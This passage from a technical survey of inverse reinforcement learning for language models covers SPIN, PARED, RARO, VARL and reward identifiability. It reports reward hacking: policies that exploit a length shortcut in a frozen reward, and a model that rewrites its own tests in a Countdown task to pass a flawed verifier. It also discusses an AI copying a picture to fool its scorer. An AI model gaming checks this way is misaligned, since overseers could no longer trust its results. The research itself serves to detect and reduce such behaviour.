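Fu and colleagues tested this by moving the wall in a maze, and by disabling and shrinking two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot. In the maze, only the version whose reward depended solely on the situation reliably led new policies to the goal. The damaged robot, retrained on that kind of reward, learned to crawl forwards on its hind legs and scored 130. Retraining on the true reward gave 316, and a policy carried over from GAIL scored −59. When nothing was changed, restricting the reward in this way lowered the score on the running robot HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892.

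The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may also matter. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends on-policy training while inferring the reward, because samples from older policies can distort it. Once the reward moves to a new environment, the paper recommends a method that reuses old samples. None of this applies directly to a language model when its whole response is treated as one action, because a reward that depended only on the prompt would give every response to that prompt the same score.

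### Both steps in one loss

Alternating between training a reward function and training a policy requires keeping both in memory and running reinforcement learning in every round. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced a shortcut called SPIN, which trains only the policy. Zeng and colleagues derive SPIN from these two alternating steps.

Let π_t be the policy at the start of a round. The first step fits a reward to demonstrations y and samples y′ from π_t with the Bradley–Terry loss. The second step trains the policy on that reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_t. The closed-form policy expresses the gap between two rewards through log probability ratios, which can therefore replace the rewards in the first step's loss:

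$$L(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly, with the log ratio serving as the reward. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit, explains that the loss is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response and the older policy's sample as the rejected one. At the end of each round, developers replace the old policy with the new one and sample fresh responses from it.

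If the policy's samples already come from the same distribution as the demonstrations, no change to the policy can lower the loss on average. The SPIN paper proves that training converges only when these distributions match, and it acknowledges that a fixed set of human demonstrations therefore limits performance.

Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with the two-step method, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the starting model scored 5.37. SPIN raised this to 6.16 in its first round, but the score fell to 3.29 in the second. The two-step method reached 6.33 and then 6.60. Zeng and colleagues had expected the two-step method to generalise better because reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, while SPIN uses samples from the policy as it was at the start of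 the round. SPIN's drop may be specific to this set-up, since the SPIN paper reports significant gains across a range of benchmarks.

### A reward fitted once and frozen

How much refitting matters for a language model is the subject of an experiment by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their method, PARED, resembles GAIL but has a deliberately simple discriminator, which receives only eight named features of each response:

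- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which a separate language model gives on a scale from 1 to 10
- five numbers for how much of the response belongs to each of five topics, which a statistical model identifies from patterns of word use
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and the product of every pair, 44 terms in all. The reward is log D, so the weights show which terms raise or lower it.

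GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience had its own discriminator, but both shared one policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the main runs, this model was first fine-tuned on the demonstrations with supervised learning, then trained with reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, with a KL penalty. After a short warm-up, the refitted version updated its discriminators with every new batch of responses. Each update gave equal weight to the original data and to a mix of recent responses and matching demonstrations. The frozen version kept its first discriminators throughout.

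With the frozen reward, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. This happened because the adult discriminator gave positive weights to both length (+2.57) and squared length (+2.75). Ignoring products with other features, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds that a response counts as a demonstration, which multiplies the odds by about eleven.

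Wiliński and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores a random demonstration above a random policy response, where 0.5 is chance. Under the frozen reward, AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's responses outscored GPT-5.1's demonstrations about 92% of the time. But their real quality had dropped. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, chose them over the original Qwen model's responses in 58.1% of decided comparisons, down from 79.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The KL penalty did not prevent this reward over-optimisation.

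With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, AUC stayed near 0.54 and the win rate rose to 85.8%. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with refitting beat the one trained without it 84.2% of the time. Length was still one of the features, but writing longer responses stopped increasing the reward once the discriminator was trained on the policy's long responses as well as the demonstrations.

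Freezing did much less harm in the other runs. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model:

| Features | Starting point | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | After supervised fine-tuning | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Seven, without length | After supervised fine-tuning | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

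An engineer who had noticed the length weights could have removed the feature and done nearly as well without refitting. But this fix works only if someone has spotted the shortcut, and few reward functions have weights that people can read. Wiliński and colleagues mention that VARL, which combines a discriminator with a verifier, encountered the same length shortcut when its discriminator was given whole stories.

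A good discriminator is not necessarily good at choosing between responses. In a separate test, Wiliński and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and picked the one with the highest inferred reward. The discriminators separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses well, with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. Yet the chosen response beat a random one only 58.2% of the time, and for adults the result was compatible with no benefit. The 16 candidates were often similar, so choosing among them could make little difference. The discriminators' success may also have come partly from recognising which model wrote a response. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, the AUC across both audiences fell from 0.875 to 0.676.

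The gains were smaller with a different policy, Gemma 3 4B. After supervised fine-tuning, its win rate against the original Gemma model was 50.1%. PARED with refitting raised this to 61.8%, with the improvement concentrated in answers for children. A much simpler reward, the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, reached 75.9%. On Qwen, PARED did better than the plain average, with 85.8% against 73.8%. Learning the feature weights from demonstrations therefore helped on Qwen but not on Gemma. All these win rates come from a single language-model judge, which may favour the style of one method, and the demonstrator was also a language model.

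### When the policy catches up

A discriminator can reward only the differences it detects, so its signal weakens as the policy improves. Suppose the kettle policy has reached 68% for A, 21% for B and 11% for C. The optimal discriminator's output, D, is then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 respectively, and log D differs by only 0.06 between the best and worst replies, compared with 1.08 at the start of training. An engineer would need roughly 4,300 replies from each side to establish that the demonstrator sends A more often than the policy does. With fewer, the reward mostly reflects chance differences between the samples. RARO, a method for training language models to reason from expert answers, includes several fixes for this.

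Supervised fine-tuning makes the difficulty appear earlier, because the policy already resembles the demonstrations when reinforcement learning starts. In the Qwen runs, AUC started at 0.83 with the original model but at only 0.52 after fine-tuning. This may be why the length shortcut took over only in the fine-tuned run, where almost no real difference was left to reward and the policy could gain more by exploiting an accidental feature of the fitted reward.

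The improvement with refitting is harder to explain, because a closer overall match to the demonstrations on the eight features can't account for it. The fine-tuned policy's win rate rose from 79.0% to 85.8%, but the measured distance between its features and the demonstrations' also grew, from 0.0075 to 0.0236.

### The copied picture

Wiliński and colleagues could trace the shortcut because length was one of their features. Christiano's 2016 discussion of reward design describes a case where the fault is much harder to detect. A system that is supposed to draw an original picture modifies an existing one instead. The person scoring the result may be smarter than the system and still give it full marks, because they would have to check every existing picture to rule out copying, while the system only had to look at one. The scorer also lacks the system's information about how the picture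 was produced.

Inferring the reward from an artist's original work does not remove this problem. If the inferred reward is a learned function that scores pictures, it has the same blind spot as the human scorer. Christiano considered this the most serious objection to inverse reinforcement learning, and thought direct supervision was more promising unless someone could answer it.

Engineers can show a human scorer how the system made a picture, for example by revealing which images it looked at, or train the system to point out similarities to its training data. Christiano saw difficulties with this, since the system may have memorised a picture instead of looking it up, and an honest explanation may lower its score. A discriminator can't be given such information at all, because it has to judge pictures without being told who made them, and a record of the system's internal workings would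 reveal that.

Refitting answers part of the objection. A human scorer's blind spot persists until someone notices it, whereas a refitted reward can respond to a new kind of output without new labels, as PARED's did to long responses. In principle, refitting also works for copying, because the artist's pictures are original and the system's are not, so the optimal discriminator would separate them. But a real discriminator has to find that difference, which takes the same exhaustive comparison that the human scorer couldn't do. A search tool would make the comparison easier for both, but other faults may leave nothing for such a tool to find.

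Wiliński and colleagues prove exactly where this limit lies for PARED's simple discriminator, which can learn nothing more once the demonstrations and the policy's responses have the same averages for the features, their squares and their products. For example, a policy might invent a refund rule when replying to customers with broken kettles. If the model that scores helpfulness doesn't detect this, the false reply can have the same eight features as a true one, and no amount of refitting will lower the false reply's reward.

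Christiano suggested defining the reward over possible states of the world instead of over outputs. Such a reward would be low in any world where the picture was copied, however original it looked. To use it, a system would have to plan with an explicit model of the effects of its actions, and Christiano did not know whether the most effective methods would work that way.

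## Whether an inferred reward beats copying the demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning needs neither a reward function nor samples from the policy, so it takes much less computation than inferring a reward and then optimising it. Both methods use the same demonstrations and can, in theory, produce the same policy, but several teams have found that inferring a reward first produces a better one.

### One likelihood, one optimum

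Supervised fine-tuning looks for the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward whose best policy makes them most probable:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]$$

Zeng and colleagues point out that the two problems have the same objective. The second only adds the constraint that the policy must be the best one for some reward under the usual KL penalty.

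If the reward can be any function at all, this constraint rules out nothing. Take any policy π and define the reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The closed-form policy multiplies the reference policy by exp(r/β), which gives π again. Every policy is therefore the best one for some reward, provided the reference policy gives some probability to everything π does. In the broken-kettle example, both methods end with a policy that sends the three replies 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, as the demonstrator does.

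Sampling from the policy adds no information about the demonstrator, because no person judges the samples. Any advantage over copying the demonstrations must come from something else, such as a restriction on the reward function or the fact that real training doesn't reach the optimum.

Engineers can also train a policy with a lower β than they used to infer the reward. With the kettle rewards, the policy would then send the highest-reward reply more often than the demonstrator did, whereas fine-tuning on the demonstrations would train it to match how often the demonstrator sent each reply. Sending the highest-reward reply more often is an improvement if the demonstrator's other replies were mistakes, but not if they suited some customers better.

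### Errors that compound over a long response

The oldest argument against copying demonstrations is that mistakes compound over long tasks. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token after text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use the model continues its own text. After a mistake, it faces a situation that the demonstrations may not cover, where it is more likely to make another. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason copying actions is unreliable.

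Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at each token and never recovers. A 100-token reply then contains about 5 bad tokens on average, while a 1,000-token reply contains about 368, roughly 75 times as many. A model that recovered immediately would average one bad token in the longer reply. Zeng and colleagues cite a theoretical result with the same pattern, in which the bound on how far copying falls short grows with the square of the task's length. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own text, including its slips, so the policy can learn to recover.

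Zeng and colleagues also describe newer work that disputes this. In its analysis, a policy that exactly minimises the fine-tuning loss does not fall further behind the demonstrator on longer tasks, and experiments support this result. This is possible because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the loss measures the mismatch over the whole response. If training reduces the KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over responses and the model's to 0.02, then by Pinsker's inequality the two distributions differ by at most 0.1 in the probability of any event. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the model's average is then within 0.1 of the demonstrator's, however long the responses are.

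The model in the slipping example does not fit nearly that closely, because it has a 63% chance of at least one slip in 1,000 tokens. The dispute therefore depends on how well models trained in practice fit whole responses. Zeng and colleagues note that exact minimisation is impossible for neural networks, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. They add that language is simpler than the environments researchers usually use to test copying, since appending a given token to a given text always produces the same result.

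The older problem seems to recur in a recent experiment. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 stories people posted on Reddit. The fine-tuned model's stories resembled human ones on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in loops. When a language-model judge compared each model's stories with human ones, it chose the fine-tuned model's less often than the original model's. Damani and colleagues attribute this to small errors that compound.

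### When the policy cannot match the demonstrator

Fine-tuning and discriminator training penalise different errors, which matters when a policy has too little capacity to match the demonstrator exactly. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the policy, which averages over the demonstrator's responses. Training on a discriminator's log-odds minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the demonstrator, which averages over the policy's responses. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the demonstrator exactly.

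Suppose the demonstrator offers a refund in 49.5% of replies and a replacement in another 49.5%, and sends a muddled mixture of the two in the remaining 1%. A small model can manage only one of two policies:

| | Spreads evenly | Commits to refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, replacement, muddle | 33%, 33%, 33% | 98%, 1%, 1% |
| Divergence that fine-tuning minimises | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Divergence that discriminator training minimises | 0.91 | 0.63 |

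Fine-tuning favours a policy that covers everything the demonstrator does, even if a third of its replies are muddled. Discriminator training favours one that covers only half that range but seldom sends anything the demonstrator wouldn't. The second policy is clearly better for customer service, but a fiction writer might object to losing half the range.

However, inverse reinforcement learning does not have to narrow the range of a model's outputs. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied it to fixed fine-tuning datasets, without generating new samples. According to Zeng and colleagues, the method kept the model's output diverse while maximising task performance.

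### Checking an answer and finding one

A reward function may also be easier to learn than a policy, because judging an answer can be easier than producing it. In the Countdown puzzle, the player must write an expression that uses each of four numbers once and equals 24. For 19, 11, 48 and 6, one solution is 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). Checking this takes three operations, but finding it means searching through up to 7,680 expressions (24 orders of the numbers × 64 choices of operations × 5 ways of placing the brackets).

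A reward function for this puzzle only has to evaluate the expression and compare the result with 24. If a learner considers only simple reward functions, a modest number of solved puzzles might be enough to identify this one. The likelihood equivalence then no longer holds, because most policies are not optimal for any simple reward and the learner can ignore them. Reinforcement learning can then search for expressions that score well, which takes computation but no more demonstrations. A model that copies solutions has to learn how to search from examples that show only the result.

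The advantage of an inferred reward over copying the demonstrations should shrink when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. For example, an advanced mathematics problem may have a one-line answer that nobody can confirm without solving the problem again.

### RARO: a critic that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tried both kinds of problem. Their method, RARO, teaches a language model to reason from questions paired with expert answers. It repeats four steps:

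1. The policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A critic receives the question, the policy's answer and the expert's answer, with no indication of who wrote which. It also reasons in words, then names the answer it takes to be the expert's or calls a tie.
3. On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. The policy earns 1 if the critic takes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
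4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy and the critic, which are the same language model with different instructions.

Letting the critic call a tie addresses the weak signal that a discriminator gives once the policy's answers are close to the demonstrations. When the critic can't distinguish two answers, guessing gives it a reward of 0.5 on average, and calling a tie gives it slightly more. The policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. After about 150 training steps, the critic called a tie around 70% of the time.

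RARO's expert answers come without reasoning, which gives fine-tuning a problem of its own. A model that reasons first can reach the same answer a by many chains of reasoning z, so the probability of the answer to a question q is a sum:

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_{z}\pi(z,a\mid q)$$

No computer can sum over every possible chain of reasoning. Fine-tuning on the bare answers avoids the sum by training the model to answer without reasoning. This optimises a different likelihood from the one that matters for a reasoning model, so the theoretical equivalence has no practical use here.

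For Countdown, GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and the policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model solved 2.0% of the test puzzles before training, 40.7% after fine-tuning and 54.4% after RARO. Training with a verifier that checked each expression reached 57.7%. RARO's policy learned to try combinations and discard the ones that failed, and it solved the puzzle above on its twentieth attempt.

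RARO's advantage over the fine-tuned model depended on how many tokens it could use to reason. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 40.7% at every token budget. RARO's was 33.1% with 256 tokens, level with the fine-tuned model's at 512, and 61.3% with 4,096.

Cai and colleagues chose DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, because checking its answers can be as hard as finding them. The demonstrations were the dataset's reference answers, without the worked solutions. The demonstrations for a third task were about 40,000 poems by human poets. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem, then judged whether the policy's poem was better than the original.

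| Training method | DeepMath accuracy, 1.5B | DeepMath accuracy, 7B | Poetry win rate, 1.5B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 35.7% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning | 34.5% | 48.6% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the answer's probability | 37.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 41.3% | 57.5% | 7.8% | 25.0% |
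| Verifier | 50.9% | 66.2% | – | – |

At 7 billion parameters, RARO beat fine-tuning on DeepMath by 15.2 points. Much of this gap exists because RARO's policy reasons and the fine-tuned one doesn't, which plausibly also explains why fine-tuning scored slightly below the untrained model. The method in the fourth row is a fairer comparison because it also uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, but its reward is the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer after its own reasoning. RARO beat this method by 8.2 points.

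The DeepMath critic's task may have been easier than judging mathematics. The critic was always given the reference answer, so it could call a tie whenever the two answers were equivalent, without solving the problem. A verifier makes much the same comparison. But in a later test without reference answers, the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the critic picked a winner through a knock-out tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic could distinguish better answers from worse ones to some extent.

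Poetry has no reference answer to match, so the rise in win rate against human poems from 5.9% to 25.0% is the better evidence for tasks without a verifier. RARO's poems still lost three times out of four, and the rewards swung up and down during training. The result also depends on how GPT-5 judges poems.

Most of the gain disappeared when the critic was poorly designed. These runs used DeepMath and the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

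| Version of RARO | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% | Stable |
| Critic doesn't reason first | 35.9% | Critic always calls a tie |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | Policy's reward becomes noisy |
| No ties | 38.6% | Critic has to guess between equal answers |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% | Large swings, then constant ties |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | More memory needed |

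The store of past answers supplies half of the critic's training pairs. Without it, the policy can return to an old trick that the critic no longer detects. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it is uncertain how much accuracy is lost by using separate models. But without the critic's reasoning or the stored answers, RARO did no better than the 35.7% from fine-tuning, so a learned reward does not always beat copying. RARO also needs more training steps than training with a verifier, and each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

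### VARL: adding human style to a verifier

Damani and colleagues studied tasks where a verifier exists but misses part of what people want. A programmer with a one-line bug would rather have a one-line fix than a new program that passes the same tests. Their method, VARL, multiplies two numbers:

$$R(x,y)=\text{(1 if the verifier passes } y\text{, otherwise 0)}\times D(x,y)$$

D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is a demonstration, and the discriminator continues to train alongside the policy. A response that fails the verifier gets zero reward, however human it looks. Among responses that pass, those that look more human get a higher reward.

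For bug fixing, the demonstrations were people's own fixes to 22,000 faulty Python programs, and the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone also reached high accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to.

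Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy, even though the demonstrations contained the necessary information. Suppose that every human fix passes its tests, half of the policy's fixes fail, and the two otherwise look alike. An optimal discriminator would give failing fixes a score of 0, because people never write them, and passing fixes a score of 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67, so its score would work as a verifier.

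The real discriminator did not learn to do this. The size of an edit is visible in every example, but correctness depends on what the program does when it runs, which a model has to work out from the code. Examples of correct work therefore taught the policy to imitate the look of such work much more easily than to produce it. Judging correctness was too hard here for the reward to help.

RARO's results on mathematics are consistent with this. Its critic reasons before deciding and compares the answer with the expert's, whereas VARL's discriminator takes a single fix and directly outputs a probability. When Cai and colleagues removed either the reasoning or the comparison, most of RARO's advantage over fine-tuning also disappeared.

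In the story experiment, a language-model judge replaced the verifier and decided whether the policy's story was better than a human one. VARL raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did marginally better, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other method. VARL's stories stayed more varied and closer to the human mix. Its discriminator took short descriptions of plot, style and tone as input, so that it could not rely on length.

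### A verifier that the policy can cheat

The third VARL experiment used a Countdown task with a deliberate flaw. The model had to return two files, its solution and the tests, and was supposed to leave the tests unchanged. But the verifier ran whatever tests the model returned, so the model could pass by rewriting them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated this way in 10% of them. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

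Fine-tuning followed by training on the flawed verifier led to cheating in more than 96% of responses. VARL reduced this to 1% and raised the share of puzzles the model really solved from 20% to 60%, close to what training on the original tests achieved. As with bug fixing, the discriminator alone produced little cheating but no real improvement in accuracy.

A KL penalty did not stop the cheating at any of the weights Damani and colleagues tried, because the penalty was too small relative to the reward for cheating. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats in one response out of 100. A policy that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 from that model. At β = 0.01, the largest weight in the experiment, the penalty is only 0.046, while each successful cheat receives a reward of 1. A penalty large enough to prevent cheating would also limit legitimate improvement.

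The discriminator's score for a cheating response depends on how common cheating is among the policy's responses and the demonstrations. When 96% of the policy's passing responses cheat and 10% of the demonstrations do, the optimal discriminator gives a cheating response 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96) ≈ 0.09 and an honest solution 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04) ≈ 0.96. VARL multiplies this score by the verifier's reward, so a cheating response receives almost no reward. Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards, which worked about as well for bug fixing but did much worse here, because a cheating response still receives the verifier's full point even when the discriminator detects it.

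The training record fits this account at first. Cheating began to spread at around step 30, then fell to almost zero. But an optimal discriminator would stop penalising cheating once the policy cheated as often as o4-mini, and below that rate it would favour cheating. This predicts a cheating rate of about 10%, so it doesn't explain why the rate fell to 1%. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL will not always prevent this kind of behaviour.

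### Getting more from the same demonstrations

Engineers can also fine-tune a model on demonstrations and then apply inverse reinforcement learning to the same demonstrations. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison with SPIN, the 7-billion-parameter model was already fine-tuned on UltraChat's model-written dialogues, and training it on a reward inferred from the same dialogues still improved it. Wiliński and colleagues also found that PARED could improve an already fine-tuned model. Part of such gains may come from the additional training.

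Sun and van der Schaar used the inferred reward to choose between responses instead. They trained GPT-2 to give harmless responses and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to give helpful ones, using demonstrations written by GPT-4. A reward fitted to separate GPT-4's responses from the original model's could learn to recognise GPT-4's habits. To avoid this, they first fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then fitted the reward to separate the fine-tuned model's responses from the original model's.

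This reward is higher for replies that fine-tuning made more likely, so selecting the reply with the highest reward shifts the output further in the same direction. In the kettle example, fine-tuning might raise the probability of the best reply from 33% to 70%. If the fine-tuned policy then writes four replies and the one with the highest reward is selected, the result is the best reply unless it is missing from all four, which happens less than 1% of the time. In the experiment, GPT-4 rated the helpful response selected this way above the fine-tuned model's ordinary one in 93.2% of comparisons. However, that response was selected from many, and GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations.

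Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) report the widest comparison with fine-tuning in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of worked solutions. People wrote the solutions for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Language models wrote the solutions for general science and medicine, and doctors checked the medical ones. Their method, R-AIRL, beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The gains on arithmetic were about 14 to 16 points, but several of the others were smaller than the margin of error.

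R-AIRL counts a policy's response as a good example if it reaches the same final answer as the demonstration, rather than treating everything the policy writes as bad. This keeps the reward from simply distinguishing the policy's writing from the demonstrator's, but the reward then depends on checking correctness against the demonstrator's answer. That check can't be applied to tasks with no final answer, such as writing a letter of condolence.

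## Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A driver who always takes the motorway may want to save time or avoid traffic lights. If the motorway is always both faster and free of lights, recordings of more trips won't show which. Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind leaves several reward functions possible. Some differences between these functions never affect what a policy does, but others matter once the environment changes, for example when roadworks make the motorway slow.

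### From the zero reward to potential shaping

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a perfect demonstrator does, and Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no further experiment can rule it out. But a choice model can rule it out. Suppose the probability of choosing a reply rises exponentially with its reward, and the reference policy is uniform. A demonstrator with zero reward would then send each of the three replies to the customer with the broken kettle equally often, so a demonstrator who sends A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10% must have some other reward.

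Even with that choice model, behaviour determines only the differences between the rewards of A, B and C, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing the model predicts. The constant can differ between prompts, so inferred rewards of 2 for a reply about a kettle and 5 for a reply about a toaster do not show which reply is better. This doesn't affect training, because the policy only chooses between replies to the same prompt, but it would matter to a shop that automatically sent any reply with a reward above 3.

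Tasks with several steps allow a further change, called potential shaping. An engineer picks any function Φ that gives each situation a number, its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′:

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, each situation's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting situation remains:

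$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every trajectory from the same start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold.

Suppose an electric van can drive from a depot straight to a customer or stop at a charging station on the way. The discount factor is 0.9. The charging station has a potential of 10, and the depot and the customer's location both have a potential of 0.

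| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 5 | 5 |
| Depot to charging station | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Charging station to customer | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Discounted total through the station | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 10 − 0.9 × 6 = 4.6 |

Driving straight to the customer is better by 0.4 under both rewards. The shaped reward gives the van more for going to the charging station, but the van loses that gain on the next leg.

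Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the best policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, it is the only change guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. They wanted to help engineers, who often add rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Some well-known failures came from added rewards that did not have this form. The theorem also means that someone inferring a reward from optimal behaviour cannot tell apart rewards that differ only by these changes.

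### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for many kinds of data. They assumed unlimited data, a correct choice model and a fixed environment, and let the reward depend on the situation, the action and the next situation. None of the data can determine the reward for a step that never happens. The table lists the other changes to the reward that would leave each kind of data unchanged.

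| Unlimited data | Undetectable changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every situation, from a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Action probabilities of a demonstrator who follows an exponential choice model | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting situation |
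| Noisy comparisons of trajectories of any length, including single steps | None |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | The same shaping as for noisy comparisons, multiplying by a positive number, and possibly more |

The second row covers both the maximum-causal-entropy model and a simpler one, Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses between actions by the exponential rule, but values each action as if all later ones will be optimal. The two models predict different behaviour but leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

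When a judge compares replies, noisy choices reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a reply wins shows how much better it is, but a judge who made no errors would choose the better reply every time and so reveal only the order. The order can be too little to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. For example, knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C doesn't show whether getting B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C. Skalse and colleagues stress that these advantages of noisy data depend heavily on the errors following the assumed formula.

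Supervised reward models share several of these ambiguities. When people compare only replies to the same prompt, adding a constant to the reward of every reply to that prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. Comparisons of whole replies also don't determine how to divide the reward among the tokens, because potential shaping can move reward from the last sentence to the first without changing which reply has the higher total. Numerical scores help determine the constant, because a judge who gives 7 to a reply about a kettle and 4 to a reply about a toaster has put both on one scale.

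### When the environment changes

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the policy will act in the same environment as the demonstrator. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) shows that if the demonstrator follows either exponential model, every reward that fits unlimited demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. If the demonstrator is perfect, the rewards that fit are only guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true reward. The order of the other policies stays uncertain, which matters because training often stops short of the best policy.

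These guarantees hold only while conditions such as the discount factor stay the same. In the van example, both rewards explain the driver's behaviour equally well with a discount factor of 0.9, but suppose engineers then use 0.8. Under the original reward, the value of the route through the charging station falls to 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, and driving straight to the customer remains best at 5. Under the shaped reward, the value of the charging-station route rises to 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2, so the van now goes to the charging station.

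A change in the environment can cause a similar failure even if the discount factor stays the same. Potential shaping is safe only when the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In Fu and colleagues' maze, the learned reward for turning left depended on the turn itself and not on where it led, so it sent the agent into a dead end after the wall moved.

Skalse's thesis has a starker example, in which two rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment become opposites in another. A robot on a grid can try to move up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so it goes where it aimed a third of the time and veers to each neighbouring diagonal a third of the time. The reward depends on the direction in which it actually moves:

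| Actual movement | Reward R₁ | Reward R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Up and right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down and right | 1 | 1 |
| Up and left | −1 | −3 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Down and left | −1 | −1 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

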